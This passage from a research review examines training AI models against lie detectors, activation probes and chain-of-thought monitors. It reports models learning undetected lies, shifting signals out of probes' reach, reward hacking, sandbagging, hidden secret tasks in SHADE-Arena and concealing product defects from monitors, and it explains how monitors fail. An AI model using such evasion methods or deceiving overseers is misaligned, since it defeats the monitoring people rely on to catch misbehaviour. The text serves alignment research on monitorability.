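Cundy and Gleave point out that developers of reasoning models are using ever lower values of β. This condition may therefore be hard to meet in the training runs where it matters most.

### Larger models and subtler lies

Hollinsworth and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama models from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, adjusting β during training so that every model could drift about equally far. With a detector that caught 99% of lies, the share of answers that were undetected lies fell from 34% for the smallest model to 14% for the largest. But at detection rates of 80% or less, larger reward models had a stronger preference for undetected lies. Larger models ended up more honest partly because they started more honest. Before this training, the smallest models lied in about 80% of answers and the largest in under 20%.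 The result is encouraging for developers who start with an honest model, but it doesn't show that size itself protects against evasion.

High detection rates were also easy to reach because the detector had trained on the same kind of data. When Hollinsworth and colleagues trained detectors on other datasets and set them to catch 90% of lies, the detectors wrongly flagged 3.7% to 14% of honest answers from Llama models and 43% to 67% from Alibaba's Qwen models. Experts would then have to review a large share of the honest answers, which defeats the purpose of the method.

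Hollinsworth and colleagues found a more serious weakness when they separated lies a model was instructed to tell from lies it told unprompted. The detector recognised the instructed lies almost perfectly, but at its usual threshold it flagged only 9% of the unprompted lies from the 8-billion-parameter model and 2% of those from the 70-billion-parameter model. They don't take this as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the missed lies were subtle and some disclosed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful answer did. Still, unprompted lies are the ones developers worry about. At a detection rate of 9%, the 2025 rewards would give indiscriminate lying an average of 1.73, against 1 for the truth, so a model could earn more by lying without learning to evade the detector. A developer who had measured 99% on instructed lies would wrongly expect the truth to earn more.

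### Which detectors to hold back

The study weakens the case for a blanket rule against training on detectors. MacDermott's assumption fits the run with the 57% detector but not the one with the 95% detector. Cundy and Gleave consider lie detectors safest to use for labelling when they catch over 90% of lies on relevant data, training is off-policy, the KL penalty is strong, and developers keep additional monitors out of training to check whether the model has adapted.

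The last of these matters even if developers meet the other three, because the detector they trained with can't show whether the model became honest or learned to evade it. GPT-4o could judge this only because every lie in DolusChat contradicts facts in the prompt. When a model lies about its own aims or about something it did unobserved, a judge that reads the text has no facts to check it against, so developers need a held-out detector instead.

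The detector used in training may still be useful. Many of the evasive GRPO model's answers scored below the threshold but well above truthful answers, so a lower threshold would have caught more of its lies. But the DPO model also had raised scores, even though 85% of its answers were truthful, so a developer could not have worked out which model was lying from high scores alone.

How much to hold back from training also depends on what checks would remain. In an exchange quoted in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda argues that all training relies on imperfect stand-ins for good behaviour, and that only experiments can show which are safe to use. Bronson Schoen replies that the held-out detector is what matters. Developers who train against outputs can still check the chain of thought and then the model's internals, but if they train against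 the internals they may have nothing left to check. Nanda answers that other kinds of probe may still work when one kind fails. That is possible, but evasive wording got past both the old GPT-4o judge, which read text, and the detector, which read activations.

Training against different kinds of detectors together might also make evasion harder to learn. When Anthropic trained a model against both an output monitor and a reasoning monitor, reasoning did not increase undetected misbehaviour. This may be because reasoning that helps a model plan a well-hidden offence also gives the reasoning monitor something to find. This result fits Levy's view that OpenAI's penalised model hid its reasoning because that was an easy way to avoid the penalty.

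The finding may not hold for stronger models, which may be able to plan more without writing the plan down, or to write reasoning that serves the plan and still reads as innocent. The lie-detector experiments also suggest that evasion can appear abruptly. With the better-informed reward model, lying rose from about 25% to about 90% as the detection rate fell from 88% to 70%. One model's failure to evade two monitors is therefore weak evidence of how close the next model is to succeeding, and developers who have trained against both monitors need a third to find out.

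## Freezing, refitting and rotating probes

A probe takes very little compute to fit, so developers who train against one can easily make another. They can freeze the probe throughout training and fit a fresh one at the end. They can refit it periodically as the model changes. Or they can build a pool of probes, train against randomly chosen members, and reserve the rest for the final check. The choice affects how well training works and how much the final check can still detect.

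### Fitting and scoring a linear probe

To fit a linear probe, developers take examples labelled honest or deceptive, run them through the model and record the activations at one layer, a list *h* of often a few thousand numbers. The probe gives each example the score

*z* = *w* · *h* + *b*,

where *w* holds one weight for each number in *h* and *b* is a constant. Logistic regression, the usual method, converts the score into a probability of deception, 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)), and picks the *w* and *b* that bring these probabilities closest to the labels, with a small penalty on large weights. A simpler method sets *w* to the average activation on deceptive examples minus the average on honest ones. Either way the probe measures a single direction in the space of activations, and changes in any other direction leave its score alone.

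Researchers usually report a probe's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive example scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, counting ties as half. Suppose three deceptive answers score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two honest ones score 0.5 and 0.1. The deceptive answer scores higher in five of the six deceptive-honest pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random scoring would average 0.5. A probe with an AUROC well below 0.5 still separates the two groups, but it tends to score honest examples higher.

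AUROC depends only on how the scores are ranked. If training lowers every score by the same amount, the AUROC doesn't change, but a probe with a fixed threshold may stop flagging anything. Many of the lies from Cundy and Gleave's evasive model went undetected in much this way.

### Moving information out of a probe's reach

Suppose deception initially raises the first number in *h* by 2, and the probe reads only that number. A penalty on the probe's score can make the model stop deceiving, or it can shift the signal to the second number. If the signal shifts, the frozen probe drops to 0.5, but a probe fitted to the changed model detects the signal again. If developers refit the probe during training, the penalty moves with the signal to the second number, and then perhaps to a third.

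The signal can also move somewhere no linear probe can detect it. For example, the first number could be 0 for honest answers, and +1 or −1 equally often for deceptive ones. Both groups then average 0, and a linear probe on that number does no better than chance, although the number's square separates the groups perfectly. Later layers can compute something like a square, so the model could still use the information.

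Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, worries more about refitting probes than freezing them, because developers can probably fit another working probe after training against a frozen one. Refitting every 100 steps seems likely to make models hard to probe at all, which could break other interpretability tools too, though Nanda concedes that it would probably make the training more effective.

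A commenter objected that if the signal has moved once and stayed readable, it will probably do the same next time. The reply was that repeated refitting will eventually break probing because it puts much more pressure on the signal's readability. Both can be right, because a small chance of losing the signal at each refit adds up over many refits. In a run of 10,000 steps with a refit every 100 steps, a 1% chance of permanent loss at each refit would give a 63% chance of losing the signal by the end. The actual risk depends on how large the chance per refit is in real training.

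### Schoen's objection and Nanda's answer

In a comment on Nanda's essay, Bronson Schoen objected that developers who train against a model's internals may have no held-out detector left. Schoen also worried that AI companies assume a useful technique is harmless until somebody shows that it causes obfuscation, and so would probably adopt a probe that seemed to cure reward hacking even without an uncompromised detector to check the result.

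Nanda answered that interpretability includes many tools, which need not all fail at once. Even if linear and nonlinear probes both fail, activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations) may still work. Losing the probe for one concept may also leave the probes for others intact. Nanda also doubts that a model's internals can serve as a dependable final check yet, because no existing lie detector seems trustworthy enough.

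Schoen's and Nanda's positions are closer than they sound, because Schoen needs at least one detector to keep working after training and Nanda gives reasons to expect that one will. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* points out that whether developers trained on a given detector is a matter of degree, which depends on how far its failures correlate with those of the detectors they did train on. A new tool can still fail, since researchers have trained models to evade activation monitors that those models had never encountered.

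### Frozen and refitted probes in training

Libon and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, compared the procedures directly. They trained two small models that comply with harmful requests, one of them a Llama model with its refusals removed, using only a penalty from a harmfulness probe and a KL penalty. They kept the probe frozen in some runs and continued fitting it for several steps after every model update in others.

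With frozen probes, the probe penalty fell to zero, but harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, as scored by a separate judge from the models' answers. With updated probes, harmfulness fell substantially and general ability barely changed. The method also improved honesty in a third model, Qwen3-14B. Its honesty score on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models contradict their beliefs under pressure, rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one updated linear probe and to 0.75 with a set of them.

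Nanda's forecast that refitting would train better therefore held. The feared loss of readability did not appear. Libon and colleagues fitted new linear probes from scratch to the finished models and got these AUROCs:

| Model that the new probe read | Harmfulness, Mistral 7B | Harmfulness, Llama 3 8B | Dishonesty, Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| After training against one updated linear probe | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
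| After training against a set of updated nonlinear probes | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

This is good evidence against the claim that refitting always ruins later probes, but weaker evidence that a later probe would catch a model hiding something. The new probes were trained on stock examples and tested on held-out examples from the same source, so a high AUROC shows that the model still represents distinctions such as that between harmful and harmless text. A model could represent these distinctions and still conceal its own misbehaviour.

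The improvement in harmfulness was also an odd one. Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of the trained models' responses to harmful prompts. Asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the Llama model gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, a "bomb dish". Many other responses, especially from Mistral, were broken text. The probe penalised harmful activations without specifying what a good answer looks like. (The honesty runs didn't have this problem, and the answers stayed coherent.)

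The frozen probes may have failed so completely because Libon and colleagues applied the penalty by passing gradients through the probe. Training therefore calculated how each weight affected the probe's score and could adjust the activations directly. Developers can instead use the score only as a number in the reward, so that training favours low-scoring answers without calculating how to change the activations to lower the score. One commenter on Nanda's essay expected this method to be worse, because evasion learned that way might carry over to more probes.

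In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire trained models against their own internals in several settings. In a reward-hacking experiment, the hacking stopped, but passing gradients through the probe badly degraded it. Refitting a linear probe restored detection. When no gradient passed through the score, the original probe stayed largely reliable.

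In another version of the harmfulness experiment, they had a frozen copy of the original model read the answers of the model being trained, and a fixed probe scored the copy's activations. This reduced harmfulness more than continuously updated probes did at the same level of general ability, and it left harmfulness easier to monitor in the trained model. This makes sense because the model being trained can affect the copy's activations only through the text it writes. However, this setup can't detect anything that shows only in the trained model's own activations.

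### When refitting removes the signal

Fel and colleagues could track the signal more closely in a vision model. They pasted pictures of birds onto backgrounds, always putting waterbirds over water and landbirds over land in the training images. A model can then classify every training image correctly from the background alone. To discourage this, they found the direction in the activations that separated the two backgrounds and penalised the model for relying on it.

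When they kept that direction fixed, the model began to represent the background along a different one, as in the two-number example. Recomputing the direction at intervals kept the penalty on the one the model was using. If the intervals were too long, the model could come to rely on the background again between updates. Updating every 50 steps was often enough, and accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background rose from about 85% to 95%.

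The exact formula for the penalty determined whether a later probe could still read the background. One version left the background readable but unused. Another removed it from the last layer, so even a new nonlinear probe failed. That removal is a success for a bird classifier, because the answer can't depend on information that is gone. A developer looking for deception would have to work out whether a probe failed because the model had stopped representing the deception or because the representation had become unreadable.

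Fel and colleagues did produce a representation that linear probes could barely read when they used LEACE, a method that deletes a concept from a layer by making the average activations equal with and without it. At a middle layer, the original probe's AUROC for the background fell to 0.44 and a refitted linear probe reached only 0.59, but nonlinear probes scored above 0.98. Two layers later, linear probes worked again. The information had moved from the averages into the way the activations varied together, similar to the +1 and −1 in the invented example.

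So what Nanda worried about can happen in a real network. But it happened when the researchers deleted information outright, and every penalty they applied at that layer left the original probe at 0.98 or better. Nanda's answer to Schoen also held in this case, because a more flexible probe or a later layer recovered the signal. Developers who refit during training should reserve these kinds of detectors, since another linear probe at the same layer is most likely to fail.

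### Choosing probes at random

Rotation sounds as if it should help for the same reason that surprise inspections do. But inspections work on people who prepare for the inspector they expect, and training does not prepare for anything. It adjusts the weights after each score. If developers choose one of *K* probes at random at every step, the average penalty over many steps is

(*L*₁ + *L*₂ + … + *L*ₖ)/*K*,

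where each *L* is the penalty from one probe. This is what the model would get from training against the whole pool at once, with some added noise. A change that evades one probe removes that probe's share of the penalty, and a change that evades every probe removes all of it.

If the probes rotate at long intervals instead, the model may adapt to the current probe, then either partly undo that change when another probe replaces it or keep the change while adapting to the new probe. This resembles refitting, except that the probes come from a fixed list and aren't updated when the model represents the signal differently. With either short or long intervals, most of the protection comes from the probes that are never used to train the model.

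In an initial study, *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) used an ensemble of probes to train models to be less toxic, kept other probes out of training, and fitted new ones afterwards. Using diverse probes had little practical benefit, while retraining probes at the end restored high accuracy. They conclude that ensembles are largely unnecessary when developers can retrain the probes.

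An ensemble is not quite the same as random rotation, but if the averaging argument is right, the result should roughly apply to frequent switching too. The result may carry over less well from toxicity to deception, because labels for a new deception probe are harder to get. Anyone can recognise toxic text, but a model that has learned to conceal deception may not produce any examples that developers can identify.

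### Probes that fail together

Reserving half of a pool of probes helps only if the reserved probes make different mistakes from the ones used in training. Similarly, a second alignment test adds little if it repeats the first one's errors. Developers could easily build a pool of probes that look varied but make the same mistakes.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, fitted 2,000 deception probes by giving a model the same factual statements with an instruction to be honest and with an instruction to deceive. They varied the wording of the instructions, the facts, the layer and the part of the response that the probe used. The wording explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the facts. Ten probes built from ten sets of facts with the same pair of instructions would therefore probably perform similarly.

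They then wrote instructions for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies. The resulting probes fell into four groups with similar scores. The most closely correlated group covered evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies, with correlations from 0.84 to 0.97. Some of that agreement must come from probes being right about the same examples. Developers would have to compare scores on deceptive examples alone to know whether the probes miss the same ones.

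Some of the variety among the probes was useful. The standard probe averaged an AUROC of 0.689 over ten datasets, and the best probe for each dataset averaged 0.797. But Natarajan and colleagues picked those best probes after seeing the results. When they made test sets for each kind of deception in advance, the matching probe ranked in the top three of 16 only half the time. On one of the MASK datasets, choosing the right instruction raised the AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697, which is still poor for a detector. Such a probe might be independent of the others but too weak to serve as the final check.

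A change of style can defeat many probes at once. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, fitted probes on Google's Gemma 3 models that scored nearly perfectly on ordinary text, then told the models to write in the style of characters such as a pirate, a robot or a poet. For the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, the average AUROC over eight styles fell to 0.485, even though no one had trained the model to evade detection.

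Kumar recovered much of the lost performance by adding four of the styles to the probe's training data. On the other four styles, this raised the average from 0.921 to 0.983. The starting average was far above 0.485 because the second experiment used a different layer, which suggests that the choice of layer mattered more for this model than the extra data. By contrast, Natarajan and colleagues' study found that layers had a small effect, though it used another model, tried only three layers and did not test styles. Kumar's result still gives developers some reason to add a probe at another layer to the reserve, since doing so takes little effort.

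Broader training data may not fix a shared flaw in the labels. In 29% to 41% of Kumar's "deceptive" examples, the model had been told to lie but answered correctly. The probes flagged these examples as reliably as real lies, so they were probably detecting the instruction. Reserve probes built this way could all miss unprompted lies, as Hollinsworth and colleagues' detector mostly did. Mixing kinds of deception also causes problems. On the 27-billion-parameter model, a probe fitted to instructed lies about facts scored 0.147 on lies from MASK, which means it rated honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

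Probes can also share a flaw in how they combine scores over a long response. Wong and colleagues found that as responses grew longer during training, models easily evaded simple probes that averaged over the response or read only its last piece. They switched to a probe that learns which parts of the response to weigh most. A pool of simple probes would have had the same weakness, however varied its training data.

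### Refitting to the wrong signal

The case for using a frozen probe and then a fresh one assumes that both measure the same thing. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how this assumption can fail even if the model is unchanged. The study uses a game in which a prompt tells the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite one.

Suppose a developer fits a probe for the true bit using only conversations with allies, where the model is honest. In those conversations the true bit always matches the answer the model is supposed to give, so the developer can't tell from this data which of the two the probe has learned. With rivals the two are always opposite, so a probe that has learned the expected answer will rank the true bit in reverse, and its AUROCs for the two labels must add up to 1.

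Jayabahu gave a Llama model 15 differently worded instructions to deceive rivals, without altering its weights. A probe was fitted to conversations with allies under one wording, then frozen and tested on conversations with rivals under the other 14, where it scored between 0.875 and 1.000. Probes refitted for each wording scored between 0.080 and 1.000. Under the wording with the largest gap, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986 on the same trials. Both had been perfectly accurate on held-out conversations with the ally, so the usual validation would not have revealed the difference.

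Under two of the wordings, the model lied to rivals at almost the same rate, about 80%, but the refitted probes scored 0.998 and 0.080. Differences in behaviour therefore don't explain the gap in scores either.

This complicates the advice to refit, because a developer who got 0.080 from a fresh probe might conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth when only the probe had changed. The opposite mistake, trusting the new probe because it validated perfectly on honest examples, is worse. A lie detector that compared the model's answers with the probe's readings would pass most of the lies, and would reward them if it were used in training.

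Freezing a probe doesn't always work. When Jayabahu applied a probe fitted on stated bits to a task where a model had to work the bit out, the frozen probe fell to 0.282, while a refitted one reached 1.000. Jayabahu recommends reporting the frozen and refitted scores together, and fitting truth probes on both honest and deceptive contexts, so that the true bit doesn't always match the expected answer. On a Gemma model trained to always lie to rivals, fitting on both contexts raised the AUROC from 0.006 to 1.000, though the combined data also contained about twice as many examples. This method requires examples of deception labelled with the truth, and developers who have not yet caught their model deceiving them may have none.

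## Keeping the chain of thought out of the reward

Developers need labelled examples of deception to fit a truth probe, but not to monitor a chain of thought, because the reasoning is in ordinary language. Some developers therefore try to keep the chain of thought out of the reward in every training run. This extends MacDermott's advice to save one test for the end by holding out, across a whole company, every monitor that reads reasoning, including monitors nobody has built yet. But letting the chain of thought affect the reward even once can compromise all of them.

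*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes a strict version of the policy that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz gave in 2025, which is to train only on the final output and never on the method that produced it or the technique for inspecting that method. Companies have promised somewhat less. In December 2025 Anthropic added a note to its *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (2025) saying that it had continued to refrain from training on the chain of thought. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that OpenAI aims to avoid strong pressure applied directly to the chain of thought, which leaves room for weak or indirect pressure.

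### Why unrewarded reasoning is worth reading

When an ordinary chat model thinks step by step, its reasoning is part of the output that training has shaped to look helpful and harmless. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a reasoning model is different because reinforcement learning shapes its chain of thought only through the answers it leads to. A plan to cheat can therefore appear in the chain of thought even if training would punish the same words in the answer.

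They also point to a limit of the transformer, the network design behind nearly all frontier models. A transformer passes each piece of text up through a fixed stack of layers. A result from a high layer can reach a lower one only if the model writes something down and reads it again. Any long enough series of dependent steps must therefore pass through the chain of thought. On easier tasks the model may still write out its reasoning, but only from habit, and training could remove that habit.

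The limit guarantees only that some of the reasoning is in the text, not that the text is faithful or legible. The policy also doesn't remove every threat to monitorability. Korbak and colleagues warn that reasoning could drift away from readable English during long reinforcement learning runs, because a reward for correct answers doesn't depend on legibility. Human raters who see the reasoning may prefer answers with nicer reasoning, and a reward model would learn that preference. New architectures might reason in their activations and write nothing. Korbak and colleagues therefore also want developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and use them in decisions, for example by going back to an earlier version of a model if monitorability has declined.

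A test in Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) gives some idea of how much a monitor's feedback helps a model evade it. Anthropic took records of reward hacking that its training monitor reliably detected and asked Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released only to selected customers, to make the hacking less noticeable by rewriting them. With one attempt, the model lowered detection rates by 1% to 60%, but the monitor still detected every hack often enough for it to count as a severe issue. When the model could make up to 50 edits over ten rounds and read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, it got about 40% of the hacks below that threshold. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically harsh because it doesn't train against this monitor. That is a fair point only as long as Anthropic keeps to that policy.

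### The case for training on some reasoning

Developers want some things from a model that its output doesn't show. Neel Nanda gives the example of whether a model behaved well for the right reasons or only because it knew someone was watching. A reward based on the output alone is the same in both cases. Nanda was writing about a model's internals, but the chain of thought may contain the same information.

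Korbak and colleagues accept part of this argument. Process supervision, which rewards the steps of the reasoning as well as the result, might make models reason more safely and help people supervise tasks whose results are hard to judge. They think developers might be justified in using it if it greatly improved alignment with only a small loss of monitorability. They warn that an unconditional commitment to preserving the chain of thought as it is could rule out such methods.

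*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* goes further and tentatively favours using more imperfect measures of good behaviour in training. Its author thinks that training on how good the output looks has worked fairly well so far, and that a model that starts out mostly aligned is less likely to respond by scheming. The researcher John Wentworth, whom the essay discusses, would also treat outputs and reasoning alike, but he draws the opposite conclusion. He thinks penalising bad outputs rewards bad behaviour that looks good, so developers shouldn't do that either.

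The difference between training on outputs and training on reasoning may be only practical. Developers have to train on outputs, because outputs are what users get. They give up much less by leaving the reasoning alone, and they can still train on it later if they find a safe way, whereas the damage from a bad reward is harder to undo.

Even a reward unrelated to misbehaviour can make a chain of thought a somewhat worse explanation of the model's answer. Long reasoning is expensive, so developers sometimes reward short chains of thought. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, with such a reward for 200 steps. They had another model rate how completely and clearly each chain of thought explained the answer. On a set of hard science questions, the average rating fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. A developer who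 tracked only cost and accuracy would have missed this modest loss.

### How OpenAI measures monitorability

In December 2025 OpenAI introduced 13 evaluations with 24 test environments, which measure monitorability in three ways:

- Intervention evaluations change something in the task, such as adding a hint, and test whether a monitor can find the reason for the model's change in behaviour.
- Process evaluations use problems with few possible solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires one of a few theorems. Experts list the solutions, and the monitor has to identify which one the model used.
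- Outcome-property evaluations use behaviour that researchers can check independently, such as reward hacking on a coding task, and test whether the monitor can predict it.

The score, g-mean², is the share of positive cases the monitor flags multiplied by the share of negative cases it doesn't flag. A monitor that flags 80% of hacks and clears 90% of honest attempts scores 0.72. Flagging everything scores 0, and flagging a random half of cases scores 0.25.

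Intervention evaluations need to account for answers the model would have given without the intervention. Suppose a model gives a certain answer 60% of the time with a hint and 20% of the time without it. The hint accounts for only two thirds of the answers in the first case, so a monitor can't be expected to find its influence in all of them.

In almost every setting, monitors did substantially better with the chain of thought than with actions and outputs alone, and longer reasoning was easier to monitor. Exceptions included Scruples, a test of whether monitors can detect reasoning about pleasing the user, where monitorability was very low. OpenAI also found that a smaller model reasoning for longer could be nearly as capable as a larger one reasoning briefly, and easier to monitor. It calls the extra computation a "monitorability tax".

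When OpenAI asked models follow-up questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?", monitors improved, but they improved less if they saw only the model's reply and not its new chain of thought. The models therefore disclosed more in their reasoning than in their answers, as one would expect if training had shaped the answers but not the reasoning. OpenAI calls these results preliminary.

### The effect of reinforcement learning

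OpenAI tracked monitorability through two of its frontier reinforcement learning runs and found that it rose in the early steps, then changed little. This is some evidence that ordinary rewards for results don't make the chain of thought much harder to monitor at that scale, but it comes from only two runs, and OpenAI doesn't rule out a decline in much larger ones.

The score did fall late in a run on one evaluation, which tested for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. Guan and colleagues traced the fall to noise. They sample the model 30 times with each intervention and 30 times without it, and they had kept every problem on which the intervention seemed to have any effect. With so few samples, an intervention that does nothing will seem to work about half the time. The monitor is then penalized for failing to find sandbagging that never happened.

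They now use 60% of the samples to decide whether a problem's effect is large enough to be credible and the other 40% to calculate the score. If they used the same samples for both, the problems that qualified by luck would also have exaggerated effects. With this correction, too few problems remained after about step 600 to report a score.

The correction removes the evidence of a decline, but it doesn't show that sandbagging stayed easy to monitor, because the model was hardly sandbagging by then. The better models behave in tests, the less these evaluations can measure how visible their misbehaviour would be. OpenAI has kept evaluations of harmless reasoning for that situation, but it doesn't know how well they predict failures in real use.

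### When reasoning reached the reward by accident

Anthropic describes its safeguards in terms similar to MacDermott's. It treats its monitoring and alignment audits as a "test set" and doesn't train against them. When they find a problem, Anthropic builds a small evaluation that reproduces it, uses that evaluation to compare possible fixes, and takes the training data for the fix from a source separate from both. This should keep the audits reliable for longer, because developers can test repeated attempts at a fix on the small evaluation instead.

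But during Mythos Preview's training, a technical error gave the code that calculates rewards access to the chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. The error was confined to computer use, office tasks and a small set of science and mathematics environments. It also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Code with access to the reasoning may not have used it. But in some cases the reasoning was passed to preference models, which may well have given higher scores to reasoning that looked good.

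Anthropic later found more cases and admitted it had previously believed almost all the leaks were fixed. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes Anthropic's August 2026 estimates of the share of training episodes affected: 5.1% for Mythos Preview, 2.7% for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, 1.4% for Claude Opus 4.7, and under 0.3% for Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8. The figure for Mythos Preview is lower than in April, perhaps because it leaves out exposed episodes that Anthropic never trained on.

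In April Anthropic did not know whether the exposure had changed the model's reasoning, but thought it plausible. One result from SHADE-Arena suggested that it had. The test gives a model an ordinary task and a secret one, and checks whether it can do both without a monitor noticing. When the chain of thought was long, earlier models almost never succeeded, while Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time. According to thezvi, Anthropic concluded in August that the exposure had made the model substantially harder to monitor, though it saw no sign that the reasoning had become less faithful.

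The SHADE-Arena figures fit that conclusion, since Opus 4.6 had far less exposure than Mythos Preview. They can't establish it alone, because Mythos Preview was also much more capable and might have kept secrets better regardless of exposure.

The damage from faulty runs may also carry over to later models. Early in Mythos Preview's training, Anthropic used transcripts from earlier models, which had themselves learned from still earlier ones. Some of the oldest models had incentives to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. A new model could pick up that habit from the transcripts even if its own reward didn't depend on the chain of thought.

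Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* counts the April disclosure as at least the second independent incident, and argues that it significantly reduces confidence in the model's reasoning as a guide to its intentions. That seems right, because outsiders have to trust both a company's intention to leave reasoning unrewarded and the software meant to enforce that policy. In this case, the software failed repeatedly even though the company was trying to follow the policy.

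### Training a model to be easier to monitor

Anwar and colleagues propose adding a stage of training to improve monitorability. Other researchers, including MacDermott, had already tried rewarding models when a monitor judged them accurately, but the gains were limited and inconsistent. Anwar and colleagues instead reward the model when its chain of thought carries information about its output that the prompt alone doesn't provide, and they use no monitor in training.

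For each prompt *x*, the model writes a group of *n* chains of thought, *z*₁ to *z*ₙ, each followed by an output. The reward for an output *o* and its own chain of thought *z* is

(1/length of *o*) × [log π(*o* | *x*, *z*) − log((1/*n*) Σₖ π(*o* | *x*, *z*ₖ))],

where π is the probability that the model assigns to the output. Suppose there are four chains of thought, and an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own and 0.1 after each of the others. The average is 0.275, and the part in square brackets is log(0.8/0.275), or about 1.07. If the output were equally likely after all four, that part would be zero, because reading the right chain of thought would tell you nothing about which output followed.

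On average, this reward estimates the mutual information between reasoning and output, given the prompt. Anwar and colleagues concentrate it on the least informative 75% of each group, so that the model can't do well just by improving reasoning that was already clear. They also penalise changes in which outputs follow a given chain of thought. This limits arbitrary changes in behaviour and discourages the model from giving old words new private meanings.

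The method was tested on two models that other training had taught to hide misbehaviour. One, a small Qwen model, had learned to write faulty code that passed the visible tests in coding tasks while evading a monitor. The other was a version of GPT-OSS-120B that played a customer-support agent. Training on invented documents had taught it to conceal product defects, and the documents warned that it would be shut down if a monitor noticed it reasoning about them. Its chain of thought had never been subject to any reward, so leaving reasoning unrewarded would not have prevented the concealment.

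| Model | Misbehaviour before → after | Share the monitor caught | Undetected misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 86.3% → 26.6% | 1.4% → 37.4% | 85% → 17% |
| Customer support | 55.6% → 24.5% | 39.5% → 93.1% | 34% → 2% |

(The last column multiplies the average misbehaviour rate by the average share missed. The customer-support rates cover only conversations about products with a defect.)

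These are large improvements, although the customer-support model still denied defects far more often than before it read the documents (0.7%). Much of the benefit came from better behaviour. The coding model's rate of genuine solutions rose from 11.2% to 48.6%, mainly because it wrote more of the kind of reasoning that had already led to correct code. It also became easier to catch when it cheated.

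Without the penalty on changed outputs, the coding model cheated in only 10.7% of attempts, but it produced genuine solutions in only 20.7%. The monitor also wrongly flagged 20.1% of attempts that weren't hacks, compared with 3.9% under the full method.

The method also recovered 56% of the monitorability that GPT-OSS-120B had lost to the reward for short reasoning on science questions, while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics it recovered only 24%. It also helped models that nobody had deliberately damaged. On HarmBench, a test with harmful requests, two monitors and a probe on the activations each became about ten percentage points better at predicting whether a response would be safe.

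There is less evidence that the reasoning came to matter more to the answers. Before training, 41.9% of GPT-OSS-120B's chains of thought on science questions contained a passage that measurably changed the probability of its answer. After training, 45.5% did, but the difference is within the margin of error, and the chains of thought had grown from about 71 sentences to 115.

### Whether a trained quality can still be evidence

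Once a model has been trained on the mutual-information score, a high score is no longer independent evidence that its reasoning is readable. The monitor's catch rate is still independent evidence, because the monitor's verdicts were never part of the reward and, in the coding experiment, separate unit tests identified which attempts were hacks.

Bayes' rule can measure how strongly a clean chain of thought indicates honest work. Before the extra training, the coding monitor passed 98.6% of hacks and 97.1% of other attempts, so a pass was no evidence of honest work. Afterwards it passed 62.6% of hacks and 96.1% of other attempts, a likelihood ratio of about 1.5 in favor of honest work. That is still weak evidence, but training made it stronger, and a blanket ban on training with reasoning would have prevented this improvement.

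Developers can do this calculation only when they know which attempts were dishonest. Otherwise, they have to assume that the improvement carries over. Anwar and colleagues have not shown that it carries over to failures that arise naturally in stronger models, or that it survives later training that rewards evasion.

A model might also learn to write informative reasoning most of the time but selectively conceal things. Anwar and colleagues accept that no training objective can rule this out. After adjusting for length, they found no meaningful change in the model's ability to control its chain of thought, but they tested this on science questions, where the model had little reason to hide anything.

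The reward also depends on how well the model, rather than a person, can predict the output from the reasoning, so a code that only the model understood would score as highly as plain English. The penalty on changed outputs discourages new codes, but not codes the model already understood when this training began.

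## Paraphrasing reasoning to destroy hidden messages

A paraphraser targets private codes directly by rewording the reasoning so that only its plain meaning should survive. How much this helps depends on where in the process the rewording happens.

### Before the answer or before the rater

Developers can have a paraphraser rewrite a model's chain of thought, then have the model answer from the new version. Only information that survives the rewriting can then carry over from the reasoning to the answer. For this to work, the model must lose access to both the original text and the activations it stored while writing that text. Models normally keep these activations to avoid reprocessing the whole text for every new word.

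Paraphrasing the chain of thought only once, at the end, isn't enough. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* that a model could do a lot of hidden reasoning and then state the result in ordinary words. The paraphraser would destroy the hidden steps after the model had finished using them, but leave the result intact. The paper therefore considers paraphrasing the whole chain of thought after every step, or every few steps.

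Developers can also paraphrase the reasoning before a rater (a person, a monitor or a reward model) scores it. This removes phrasing that raises the score without changing the content, such as a confident tone. It also removes signals to a rater that might be colluding with the model. But it doesn't limit what the model can pass to itself, because the model still answers from its original text.

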